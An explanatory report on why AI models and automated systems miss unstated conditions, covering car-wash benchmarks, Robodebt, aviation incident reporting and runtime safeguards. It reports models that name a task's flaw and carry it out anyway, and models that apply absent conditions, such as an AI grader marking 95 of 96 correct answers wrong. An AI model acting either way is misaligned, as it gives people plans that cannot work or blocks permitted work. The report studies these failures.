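A harder test with pictures and videos had appeared in October. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested 25 models on what a scene implies but does not show directly, such as whether a vehicle would fit between two parked cars or why somebody running after a bus stops. Twenty people got 93.1% of the 522 tasks right, while GPT-6 Astra, the best model in the paper, got 53.6%. Gemini 4 Argon has since moved ahead of it with 55.4%, according to Scale Labs' leaderboard.

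The researchers sorted more than 8,500 failures by cause:

- 53% involved something visible that the model had missed or misjudged, such as the size of a gap or the direction a person was facing.
- 41% involved something the model had to infer, such as a motive or an object behind an obstacle.
- 5% involved a wrong conclusion from facts that the model had got right.

These failures are closer to those of some Waymo cars, which may not have recognised construction zones. In the car-wash error, by contrast, the models had read every word correctly.

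Reviewers threw out about 85% of the draft tasks, including those on which people disagreed, so the human score is higher than it would be on a random set of questions about pictures. But a gap of nearly 38 points is too large for this to explain. The gap is closing, though, as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 30.0% on the same tasks.

Ethan Mollick, an entrepreneurship professor who writes about AI, used Claude Fable 5.2 before its November launch. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) describes its abilities as jagged, or expert in some places and weak in others, but finds that the weaknesses are "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". He asked it to turn a notoriously difficult literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941 into something enjoyable. The model produced an accurate but joyless website with tests, and then a childish game about ringing bells.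 It did not notice either problem on its own, but it fixed each one within minutes of his complaint.

This is one person's experience with long projects, and he wasn't looking for trick questions, but it fits the other evidence about text. If a model correctly answers 97% of prompts that researchers picked because other models got them wrong, someone who asks ordinary questions will seldom get an absurd answer. People who rely on a model to interpret pictures will probably see absurd answers more often.

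### Two forces on one answer

A model that can explain how a car wash works may still recommend leaving the car behind. To find out why, Li and colleagues measured how strongly models lean towards one answer or the other.

A language model writes text a piece at a time, and at each step it gives every possible next piece a probability. Anyone can read these probabilities in an open-weight model, one whose stored numbers are free to download. The researchers took seven such models and compared the probabilities of the two answers:

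*s = ln p(walk) − ln p(drive)*

A score above zero means the model gives "walk" a higher probability than "drive". At 2.3, "walk" is ten times as probable, and at −2.3, "drive" is.

They then changed the distance in the question in 14 steps, from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. Driving to the car wash is right at every distance. For comparison, they asked the same models about going to a coffee shop, where it makes sense to walk if the shop is near and drive if it is far.

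A model that had settled the matter by noticing that the car has to be there would score below zero at every distance. None of the seven curves was flat in this way. In every model, the car-wash score fell with distance along much the same curve as the coffee-shop score, only lower by a roughly constant amount *k*:

*s(car wash) ≈ s(coffee shop) − k*

Across the models, *k* averaged between 2.0 and 10.1. The purpose of the trip therefore affected the answer, but the models weighed it against the short distance. In six of the seven models, distance outweighed purpose at short range, and the answer changed to "drive" only somewhere between 200 metres and three kilometres. A person would find it very strange to drive to a distant car wash but walk to one across the road.

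The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, output "drive" at every distance. The table compares this model's approximate figures for a very short trip with those of an invented model.

| | Coffee-shop score | *k* | Car-wash score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | 2.5 | −1.6 | Drive |
| Invented model | +8.0 | 5.0 | +3.0 | Walk |

The need for the car affects the invented model twice as much as it affects GPT-OSS-120B, but the invented model still gets the answer wrong because it starts with such a strong preference for walking. GPT-OSS-120B gets it right mainly because it barely favours walking even for a coffee 10 metres away. A right answer reached this way is fragile. In Opper's test, where the wording and distance were slightly different and the model had to give a reason, GPT-OSS-120B said "drive" only once in ten tries.

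The link between short distances and walking is a kind of shortcut, since it gives the right answer to most questions about short trips. In a separate set of 19 scenarios, each with strong, medium and weak versions of the same tempting detail, 14 models averaged 70% accuracy on the strong versions, 76% on the medium and 84% on the weak.

Li and colleagues describe how the models' answers depend on the question, but do not describe what happens inside the models. Their distance test covered only open-weight models, all much weaker than the strongest systems of December 2026. Outsiders would find it hard to repeat the test on a model that returns only text.

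### Asking the question in pairs

For models that return only text, the researchers needed another way to tell whether a correct answer depends on the unstated condition. A model may answer "drive" because the car has to be at the car wash, or because "drive" is its usual answer to such questions. Asking about someone who is going to the car wash to buy a gift card can separate the two cases. A model that used the condition will now answer "walk", while one that gave its usual answer will still answer "drive".

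Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of this sort. An unstated condition holds in one version of each pair, and a small edit removes it in the other. In one scenario, changing "couch" to "lamp" reverses the sensible choice, because a couch is too heavy to carry. They kept a pair only if human raters agreed on the right action in each version.

The measure is selectivity. It is the rate at which a model chooses the cautious action, such as taking the car, when the condition holds, minus the rate at which it chooses that action when the condition is absent. For GPT-5.4 it is

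*0.92 − 0.31 = 0.61*

A perfect score is 1. A model that always chose the cautious action would get every car-wash question right, but its selectivity would be 1 − 1 = 0.

| Who answered | Cautious action when the condition holds | Cautious action when it is absent | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
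| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |

(Selectivity comes from the unrounded rates, so the last digit can differ.)

Nine of the ten models were less selective than the raters. The comparison is a little unfair to the models because the researchers used the same ratings to choose the pairs, and so left out questions people disagreed on.

All ten models applied an absent condition more often than they missed a real one. Claude Opus 4.6 is the clearest case. It never missed a condition that held, so it would have scored perfectly on an ordinary test, yet it chose the cautious action in 18% of its answers when there was no reason to. This tendency does little harm when the question is whether to drive to buy a gift card, but it matters more when a language model is used as a monitor to judge the work of others. In a further experiment, researchers told GPT-5.4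 about the condition and then had it grade answers. In the versions from which they had removed the condition, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong.

Questions like the car-wash one remained the main exception to this caution. When an object had to be present, the ten models together chose the right action 73% of the time, compared with 92% or more for other conditions, such as whether a shop offers the service. Li and colleagues don't explain the difference. One possibility is that people write down a shop's services but almost never write that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed, so the models have read fewer examples of that condition.

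### Knowing and going ahead anyway

In some cases the models clearly had the relevant knowledge. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) define "salience bias" as the tendency to work with conspicuous details, especially numbers, and overlook what the task requires. They wrote 1,145 requests that cannot work, such as carrying water with a slotted spoon or refuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station, and added figures that invite a calculation. The right response is to point out the problem instead of producing the plan.

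The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7 from April 2026, responded correctly to 54.8% of the requests, and eight models scored below 30%. The models did worse on requests that contained more numbers.

These scores are low partly because Wu and colleagues selected requests that made a strong model fail. They tested each request on the model and rewrote it if the model handled it correctly. As they acknowledge, the results reveal weaknesses but do not measure how often such failures happen in everyday use.

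The models' behaviour when they failed is more revealing than their failure rate. GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Zhipu, mentioned the problem and then carried out the request anyway in 44% of all cases. The paper's headline figure, that this model complied 86% of the time after recognising the trap, is misleading because it leaves out the cases in which the model recognised the trap and declined. With those included, GLM-5.1 complied in a little over half of the cases in which it recognised the trap, which is still a large share given that it had just written down why the plan wouldn't work. The corresponding share for Claude Opus 4.7 is about one in six.

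The researchers then asked in other ways about the requests that four models had noticed and gone along with. When they asked only about the underlying fact, without the task or the numbers, each model gave a sound answer in more than 90% of cases. They concluded that the models have the knowledge but fail to use it.

This is convincing for the retested cases, but the models had already mentioned the problem in those cases, so it would have been surprising if they lacked the knowledge. The experiment is weaker evidence about requests where a model never mentioned the problem. Some of those failures may come from missing knowledge, though it is hard to believe that a model able to discuss thermodynamics hasn't learned that water runs through a slotted spoon.

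A model may go ahead with a request because developers train it to be helpful and people usually want an answer. A request full of figures also looks like a request for a calculation. If this explanation is right, the model is treating literal compliance as a proxy for helpfulness, because doing exactly what people ask usually helps them.

### Fixing it with instructions

If a model already has the relevant knowledge, a short instruction might be enough to make it use it. Jo (2026) tested this in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* by asking Claude Sonnet 4.5 whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away, 20 times under each condition. With no instructions, the model never gave the correct answer, "drive". When Jo added facts about the user, including the car's make and that it was parked in the driveway, the model answered correctly 30% of the time. When Jo instead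 told it to write out the situation, the task, the action and the result before giving advice, it answered correctly 85% of the time.

The task step seems to have made the difference. The model described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 right answers, and in terms of the person in the three wrong ones. A language model chooses each word partly based on what it has already written, so a sentence about moving the car makes "drive" a natural continuation.

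The fix mostly failed in a real product. Jo develops InterviewMate, a program that coaches people for job interviews and gives its language model more than 60 lines of instructions. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) first tested the four steps with only a short introduction on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, which answered correctly in all 20 tries and then in all 100 further tries. Inside the longer instructions, the same four steps produced no right answers in 20 tries with one user profile and six in 20 with another.

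Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which push the model to give its conclusion first. One reply began by wrongly recommending walking, and only then worked through the four steps and correctly noted that the car had to be there.

The explanation is plausible, but Jo did not test it by removing only those instructions, so the length of the prompt could also be responsible. Jo also did not ask Sonnet 4.6 the question on its own, so it is unclear how much of the perfect score was due to the four steps. The tests ran with the model's extended reasoning switched off. With it on, the model can work through a problem before it starts its reply, so an instruction to answer first should do less harm.

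But more reasoning only partly fixes the problem. On Tang's brainteasers, it raised the scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 by only about three points each. It helped a lot with questions about what someone really meant, but GPT-5.4 got worse at simple physics and Claude Opus 4.6 got worse at questions with tricky wording. There were only five questions of each kind, so some of these changes could be due to chance.

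Wu and colleagues had more success with instructions. When they told two models to check first whether a task was feasible, the models avoided many more of the traps. But every request in that set contained a trap, so a model that only became more cautious about every request would also have improved.

Li and colleagues could tell the difference because they tested in pairs. They tried three general instructions on four models: to think step by step, to list the necessary conditions, and to break the goal into steps. Only one of the 12 combinations clearly improved selectivity, by 0.04. Another instruction, to imagine that the most prominent thing in the question was missing, made DeepSeek R1 behave as if a condition nearly always applied, and the model's selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53.

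### What the sceptics say

Critics of these tests doubt that the questions have one obvious answer. The original car-wash question leaves out where the car is, so a pedantic reader could suppose it is already at the car wash. Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, object more generally that benchmarks are designed as if everyone shared the same common sense. They point to research in which people differed greatly in what they considered common sense. If so, some of a model's "errors" are answers that many reasonable people would give.

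Researchers can reduce this problem by discarding questions on which people disagree. Li and colleagues kept 100 of their 141 scenarios, and Guo and colleagues kept only 522 of 3,466 draft tasks. These cuts show how hard it is to write a question with one obvious answer. They also make models' failures on the remaining questions difficult to dismiss as differences of opinion.

Discarding disputed questions also inflates the human score that researchers compare models with. Other human scores are weak for different reasons. SimpleBench's comes from nine people. Headlines about questions that "any human" can answer are often based on guesses. Tang had no formal human baseline, only the expectation that an average adult would find the brainteasers trivial, and Wunderlich had expected far more people to say "drive" than the 71.5% who did.

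Even a well-made test may not predict much about how a model will do on other kinds of tasks. Researchers quoted in Stanford HAI's *Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail* warn that different abilities can share a name, and that terms like "common sense" and "reasoning" make it easy to mistake one for another. A model that scores well on questions about car washes may still have poor judgement about people.

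In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) tested 23 open-weight models on four widely used common-sense benchmarks and eight other tasks that depend on unstated knowledge, such as recognising sarcasm or an indirect request. They then checked whether the benchmark scores helped to predict performance on the other tasks, beyond what could be predicted from model size and scores on unrelated tests. The benchmarks consistently helped with only a few tasks, mainly those about false beliefs and about whether a physical story makes sense, and were of little use for sarcasm. Improved versions of the benchmarks predicted no better than the originals.

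Most of the study's 23 models were old and weak by the standards of late 2026, several of its tasks had 100 examples or fewer, and it didn't include SimpleBench or either of the two "Humanity's" tests. The study is still a good reason not to read too much into the leaderboard. Claude Fable 5.1's score of 86.6% shows that it can answer most of SimpleBench's questions, but nobody has yet shown how well that score predicts the quality of its advice when someone leaves out an obvious condition.

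## Why do known failures keep coming back?

Waymo's cars drove into closed lanes again months after a software update meant to keep them out, and a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed less than five months after the first. In both cases people already knew about the problem, so part of the explanation must lie with the organisations that build and run automated systems. An Australian welfare scheme shows this in unusual detail.

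### Thirteen fortnights of work

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government ran a scheme, popularly called Robodebt, to recover overpaid benefits. People on benefits had to declare their earnings each fortnight, and higher earnings meant a lower payment. A program compared these declarations with the tax office's figure from each employer, which often covered the whole financial year. If the two differed and the recipient didn't explain why, the program divided the employer's figure evenly over the fortnights it covered and treated the result as the person's income.

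Suppose someone earns 2,000 Australian dollars a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other 13. Their earnings for the year total $26,000, which averages $1,000 a fortnight.

| | Each of the first 13 fortnights | Each of the last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Real earnings | $2,000 | $0 |
| On benefits | No | Yes |
| Earnings declared | None required | $0 |
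| Earnings according to the program | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Supposedly undeclared | Not relevant | $1,000 |

The program treats this person as having hidden $13,000 of income while on benefits. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 (a simplified version of the real rules), the supposed overpayment is 0.5 × ($1,000 − $100) = $450 a fortnight, or $5,850 in all. A 10% penalty, which the scheme often added, would bring the bill to $6,435, even though the person owes nothing.

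The tax office's total and the division were both correct in this example, but the average matches what a person earned in a particular fortnight only if their pay is steady. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* reports that among recipients with earnings, fewer than 3% of those on youth payments and about 5% of those on Newstart, the main unemployment benefit, had a stable income over the year. Deanna Amato, whose court case helped end the scheme, had worked full-time for six months and then become a student, much like the person in the example.

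Robodebt meets the test for a common-sense failure. The program averaged income as its designers intended, and the department could have asked employers for the missing details. Anyone who knew that Amato had given up full-time work to study would have seen that spreading her earlier wages over her months as a student made no sense.

### What staff had checked

The government had been matching tax and welfare records for years. *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017) reported that the matching produced about 300,000 discrepancies a year, and that staff investigated the 20,000 or so that looked most serious. Glenn was the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government.

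A royal commission, a public inquiry with legal powers, later described those investigations. According to its overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), an officer read the file, asked the recipient about the discrepancy and, if that didn't settle it, required the employer to supply pay details. Staff also averaged income, but fairly seldom, and usually with the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the average was reliable, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023).

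Robodebt kept the averaging but dropped most of the checking. Recipients now had to show what they had earned up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Officials left the compliance team's phone number out of the letters so that people would respond online. The department planned about 783,000 reviews for 2016–17, roughly 39 times as many as its staff had done by hand in a year.

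The new scheme was attractive because it saved money. Investigating every discrepancy by hand would have cost too much, so the scheme passed the work to recipients. The government expected the budget package to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly through this measure. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* quotes the commission's finding that decision-makers judged success by the number of completed reviews and the amount saved. A wrong debt presumably counted as a saving until somebody disproved it, so the department had little financial reason to look for wrong debts.

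### Who noticed, and why it continued

The Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, had evidence of the problem before it started. In its 2014 analysis, just over 95% of the debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts staff worked out by hand, though the summary omits the size of the differences. That year, lawyers and policy staff at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, warned that averaging did not fit the legislation.

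Front-line staff noticed too. In early 2016 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote that "we are being asked to ignore evidence that no debt exists" (Macdonald, 2023, *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*). Luke Baker, who reviewed disputed decisions, told the commission that the basis for the debts had seemed "bizarre or magical" (*'Bizarre' debt notices flagged by Centrelink employees*). In September 2016 the department began sending 20,000 letters a week, and by Christmas newspapers were reporting many cases of people with demonstrably wrong debts.

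The scheme ran for almost three more years. Cabinet had approved it in 2015 after being told, in a proposal that left out averaging, that the method of assessing income would not change. When the Ombudsman's office investigated in 2017, officials misled it about the earlier legal advice. In his report, Glenn criticised the letters and the website but called the debts "accurate, based on the information which is available to DHS", and ministers then cited the report as proof that the scheme was sound. In 2018 a law firm advised in a draft that averaging was not permissible, and nobody asked for a final version. The government gave way only in November 2019, after the Solicitor-General advised that averaged income alone could not prove a debt.

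It later refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off $1.75 billion in debts. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that a judge has since approved another $475 million for about 125,000 claimants, and puts the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion.

Robodebt's failure was partly due to dishonesty. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two officials engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading the Department of Social Services in 2015 and the other by misleading the Ombudsman. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four people investigated. Robodebt is therefore a poor guide to how often well-meaning organisations repeat their mistakes. But dishonesty by a few officials doesn't explain why so many people could see the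 error and not stop it.

### Repairs that nobody records

Operators often correct a machine's small errors themselves, so its designers never hear about them. Glenn found signs of this at the department, where complaints amounted to less than 1% of the letters sent. He thought one reason might be that staff had reassessed the debts of many people who objected, without recording the objections as complaints. One woman's debt fell from $4,386.09 to $507.55 this way, and the department apparently did not count even her email to a minister as a complaint.

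The captain of Lion Air flight 043 stopped the runaway stabilizer but left the problem out of the maintenance log. The operators Bainbridge described ran their plant by hand at night, when no managers were there. Each workaround is sensible on its own, but it removes evidence that something needs fixing. How often this happens is hard to measure, because researchers have little to count when nobody records the workaround.

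### One case at a time

Organisations also tend to fix individual cases without fixing others like them. Recipients could appeal to a tribunal, and several of its members ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department complied with each ruling for the person who had appealed, but kept averaging everyone else's income. It could have appealed to the tribunal's higher level, which might have settled the question for everyone. Nobody published the lower-level decisions, so other recipients could not easily learn of them. When a woman called Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated it as zero in the hope of ending the case.

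The improvements of early 2017 followed the same pattern. The department made its letters clearer, added the missing telephone number and redesigned the website. These changes addressed the most common complaints, but the program still averaged the income of people who did not reply.

A railway accident shows that this can happen without any dishonesty. In 2005 a track circuit on the Washington Metro, part of the system that automatically keeps trains apart, failed to detect a train in a tunnel, and drivers had to brake by hand to avoid a collision. Engineers developed a better test for such circuits, but the Metro did not ensure that maintenance staff used it across the network. In June 2009 a different circuit failed to detect a stopped train, and the next train ran into it, killing nine people. In its final report, the NTSB listed the Metro's neglect of the better test among the causes.

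### One mistake, many copies

Copies of a program, such as the software in Waymo's cars, make the same mistakes. Suppose there is a 2% chance that an officer or a program has a rule wrong and so misapplies it in every case. If 100 officers handle 200 cases each, about two officers will have the rule wrong, which affects about 400 of the 20,000 cases. If one program handles all the cases, there is a 98% chance that the error affects none of them and a 2% chance that it affects all of them.

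Officers and the program both get 400 cases wrong on average, but the program's errors come all at once. When officers treat similar cases differently, their colleagues have a reason to ask who is right. Copies of a program all give the same result, so that question doesn't come up. By late January 2017, 99,404 people had Robodebts based on income averaging, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

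### Stretching what works

People are tempted to use a system beyond the limited conditions in which it works well. David Woods, an American engineer who studies how people work with automation, has called a version of this the law of stretched systems. When a system improves, organisations use it to do more work, or to work faster, and so lose the extra safety margin they could have gained. Averaging was a reasonable shortcut for an officer who had checked that somebody's pay was regular. The department then applied it to hundreds of thousands of people without that check.

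This explanation is easy to apply too widely. In *Making Automation Work*, a Communications of the ACM article written soon after the Metro crash, Woods said that the train system had "functioned as it was designed" in a situation its engineers had not envisioned. The article suggested wet leaves on the track, but investigators later found a faulty circuit, so the system had not been pushed beyond the conditions it was designed for in the way he thought.

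### Blame and authority

If investigators blame an accident on the operator, the organisation may retrain or dismiss that person and give the same machine to somebody else. Woods and colleagues argue that attributing an accident to human error is a social and psychological judgement, not a technical one, and that an investigation should start from the error instead of ending with it.

An old example supports them. During the Second World War, American bomber pilots who had just landed kept raising the wheels when they meant to raise the flaps. The psychologist Alphonse Chapanis noticed that the two controls were side by side and looked almost the same, and that pilots of a transport aircraft with different controls hardly ever made the mistake. He had a small rubber wheel attached to the wheel control and a wedge to the flap control, and the error reportedly almost disappeared. Better pilots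 would not have solved the problem so easily. Still, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson goes too far when she says in the same Communications of the ACM article that operator error does not exist, because the crew at Warsaw could have abandoned their landing, whatever the software did afterwards.

Under Robodebt, recipients were blamed for their debts. The penalty was based on the assumption that anyone with a debt calculated by averaging their income had failed to report a change in that income.

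The people who recognised the error mostly lacked the authority to stop it. Taylor wrote to the head of her department, but she could not stop a letter from being sent. A whistleblower reported in January 2017 that officers were not allowed to check the program's results against evidence that recipients or employers had already supplied. Tribunal members could cancel only the debt before them. Taylor retired in mid-2017, according to The Canberra Times, more than two years before the government stopped relying on averages.

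### Coming back or never leaving

Some of these explanations predict that a failure will return after somebody has fixed it, while others predict only that a failure will occur or that nobody will fix it.

| Explanation | Does it predict a return after a fix? |
|---|---|
| Operators repair errors quietly | Only if they also repair what the fix missed |
| Fixes cover only the reported case | Yes, in a slightly different form |
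| All copies share an error | No, only many failures at once |
| Use spreads beyond the design conditions | Yes, when use outgrows the fix |
| Investigators blame the operator | Yes, because the machine stays the same |
| People who see the error can't stop it | No, only that it continues |

Robodebt is mainly an example of a failure that persisted, since the averaging rule stayed in place throughout. It is good evidence about authority but much weaker evidence about why failures recur. The Metro crash was a recurrence, and it is best explained by the practice of fixing problems case by case.

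The cause may instead be technical. An organisation may want to fix the whole class of failures but be unable to say what belongs to it, which is the qualification problem again. The Metro's engineers knew which circuits to test and already had the test, so the organisation was at fault. Waymo's task was harder because construction zones vary so much.

### Why airlines repeat fewer crashes

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had taken a controller's clearance for the approach as permission to descend at once. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn TWA's.

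In 1976 the United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send confidential reports of mistakes and near misses to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names, looks for patterns and sends warnings to the whole industry. The aviation regulator, the FAA, generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. NASA now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year.

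This gives people a reason to record repairs they would otherwise keep quiet about, and it lets other airlines learn from one airline's experience. International rules likewise state that the purpose of accident investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame, and regulators can order the same correction on every aircraft of a type.

The results look impressive. Communications of the ACM gives 1.4 crashes per million departures for 1989 and 0.2 fatal accidents per million for 2008, but these figures don't count the same thing. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra published a more consistent series in 2024, covering passenger flights worldwide:

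| Period | Passengers killed |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 boardings |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million |

The risk fell by a factor of about 39, but engines, navigation and training also improved greatly over those decades, so the drop can't all be due to reporting. The history of one type of accident is better evidence. By NASA's count, windshear caused or contributed to 26 major American airliner accidents between 1964 and 1985, which killed 620 people. Investigators worked out what the wind had done in these crashes, and the FAA then required airlines to train pilots for windshear and fit warning equipment. Such accidents have been rare since the mid-1990s.

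The 737 MAX is an exception. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA instructed pilots how to respond to unwanted stabilizer movement, and the aircraft kept flying while Boeing worked on the software. In December 2018, the FAA's own analysis estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its life if nobody changed the design. The Ethiopian Airlines crash came three months later. Investigators had identified the danger quickly, but that had not been enough to get the aircraft grounded.

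### What other fields lack

Many people were willing to report the problem with Robodebt, but they had nowhere to send a report that would lead to a change. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended better ways for front-line staff to give feedback, a body to audit automated decisions, and publication of important tribunal rulings. Services Australia, the agency that replaced the Department of Human Services, says the government has accepted 56 recommendations in full or in principle. If these changes work, Australia's welfare system will have some of the means of reporting and correcting errors that aviation has had since the 1970s.

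For automated systems in general, the nearest equivalent to NASA's files is probably the AI Incident Database. Its entry on Robodebt includes The Guardian's *Centrelink debt scandal* (2017), a news story about Glenn's report. The database is useful, but because it is built largely from such stories, it mostly contains failures that have already hurt or embarrassed somebody, and few of the near misses that make up much of NASA's files.

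Other fields would find it hard to copy aviation completely. Many airlines fly the same type of aircraft, so a fault found by one matters directly to the others, while a benefits agency may be the only user of its program. Pilots are also on board when something goes wrong, and a crash anywhere is bad for every airline, whereas the officials behind Robodebt did not receive the bills themselves. Failures in other fields can also be harder to notice than a plane crash. The royal commission had no doubt that some people paid debts they did not owe because they couldn't prove otherwise, and those payments would have looked the same as any others in the department's records.

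## Which safeguards catch absurd actions, and at what cost?

Engineers can't list every exception in advance, so they also build safeguards that catch a wrong reading or action whatever its cause. Some need only a few lines of code, while the most elaborate use a second AI model to check whether the main system's behaviour makes sense.

### Impossible values

A plausibility check rejects an input or action that could not be right, whatever the main program says. Most of these checks compare a value with something the engineers already trust:

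- **A fixed range.** A range check would have rejected the 74.5-degree angle that MCAS acted on in Ethiopia, but not the Lion Air aircraft's false 18 degrees, which was high but possible.
- **The previous value.** An angle that jumps by 60 degrees in a second is almost certainly an error.
- **Another source.** A car's speed according to its wheels should roughly match its speed according to satellite navigation.

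These checks take almost no computing power to run and are easy to test. But engineers have to decide beforehand what counts as impossible, so the checks catch only the absurdities they anticipated. A tight limit will also reject some true readings when something extraordinary happens.

### Two against one

A program with two sensors can detect that their readings differ, but not which one is wrong. With three, it can use the median, the middle value when the readings are sorted. The table shows invented angle readings in degrees.

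| Situation | Readings | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sensors work | 15, 15.5, 16 | 15.5 | 15.5 |
| One fails | 15, 15.5, 74.5 | 35 | 15.5 |
| Two fail in the same way | 15, 74, 74.5 | 54.5 | 74 |

The median discards a single absurd value, however large it is. If two sensors share a fault, it discards the good reading instead.

This happened to a Lufthansa Airbus A321 climbing out of Bilbao in November 2014. Two of its three angle sensors froze at nearly the same position, and the computers used the readings from the pair that agreed. They pushed the nose down, and the aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the pilots stopped the descent.

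Suppose each of three sensors has a one-in-1,000 chance of failing on a flight, independently of the others. The chance that at least two fail is then about 3 × (1/1,000)², or three in a million. If ice or a maintenance mistake disables two together on one flight in 10,000, a shared failure is more than 30 times as likely as two independent ones. Adding a fourth sensor of the same design would do little to reduce the risk of shared failures.

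A backup that runs the same software as the main system has the same weaknesses. On the first Ariane 5 flight, in June 1996, the rocket's guidance unit and its backup ran the same program. Both failed within a tenth of a second of each other because a number was larger than the program could handle.

Voting also adds parts, weight and maintenance. It doesn't help when every sensor is right but the program checks the wrong thing, as at Warsaw, where the sensors correctly showed that the left landing gear had not compressed.

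### A thousand false alarms for one real one

Suppose one reading in a million is wrong. A check catches 99% of the wrong readings and also flags 0.1% of the good ones. In a million readings, on average:

| | Readings | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 1 | 0.99 |
| Good | 999,999 | About 1,000 |

About 1,000 of every 1,001 alarms are therefore false. Raising the catch rate to 100% would barely change this, because the good readings vastly outnumber the wrong ones. If *p* is the share of readings that are wrong, *c* the share of those that the check catches and *f* the share of good readings it flags, then

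*share of alarms that are real = pc / (pc + (1 − p)f)*

For half the alarms to be real, the check could flag only about one good reading in a million.

One way to reduce false alarms is to wait for two alarms in a row. If false alarms were independent, two in a row would occur on only one in a million good readings (0.001 × 0.001), and the check would still catch 98% of lasting errors. But false alarms often aren't independent, since a shadow that looks like an obstacle in one picture will usually look like one in the next. Waiting also uses up time that the system may need.

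How much false alarms matter depends on how the system responds to them. At this rate, a sensor that takes ten readings a second would produce about 860 false alarms a day. A program could skip those readings without anyone noticing, but a car that braked hard each time would be unusable.

### A simple controller in reserve

The Simplex design lets engineers use a controller that is too complex to verify fully, such as a neural network. This controller normally runs the system, but a decision module can switch between it and a safety controller that is simple enough for engineers to prove safe. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares the design to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

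According to *S3A* (2012), engineers have used the design in pacemakers and avionics. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which stops fighter aircraft from flying into the ground. Its safety controller performs one fixed manoeuvre, a roll followed by a pull-up.

The hard part is deciding when to switch to the safety controller. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) distinguishes states that are acceptable now from recoverable states, from which the safety controller can keep the system safe. The decision module has to switch while the system is still in a recoverable state.

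Take a car travelling at speed *v* whose safety controller brakes at a rate *a*. It needs a distance of

*d = v² / 2a*

to stop. At 20 metres per second, braking at 5 metres per second squared, that is 40 metres. If a stationary lorry is 30 metres ahead, the car hasn't hit anything yet, but braking will no longer prevent a collision. The decision module also needs a margin, because it checks only at intervals. If it checks every tenth of a second and the complex controller could be accelerating at 3 metres per second squared, it has to take over at about 43 metres.

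It also needs a rule for switching back. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) makes the decision module wait until the system has settled under the safety controller. Without that wait, rapid switching between controllers could make the system unstable, even if each controller is stable on its own.

The main drawback is excessive caution. If the engineers have to allow for a wet road by assuming that the brakes are half as strong, the stopping distance doubles to 80 metres. The car will brake on dry days for lorries that the complex controller could have handled. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes the same trade-off more generally. Switching rules that engineers work out in advance are quick to check but can be overcautious, while calculating the limits during operation takes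 more computing.

Proving that the safety controller is safe also takes a lot of work. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks while the system runs. In one case study, the design provably prevented collisions in groups of F-16s, even though the neural networks flying them sometimes gave unsafe commands.

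Simplex is poorly suited to catching many common-sense failures. *Causal Scene Narration* (2026) points out that such methods work with distances and speeds and were not meant to detect mistakes about meaning. If a Waymo enters a closed lane and nothing is within its stopping distance, a decision module of this kind would not intervene. It would also let a car drive past a stopped school bus if no child had stepped out yet.

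### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

A system needs a fallback for when it detects that it can't continue normally. For a car, the obvious one is to stop and ask a person for help. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), a Waymo that can't determine how to proceed automatically contacts remote staff, who give advice but don't take control.

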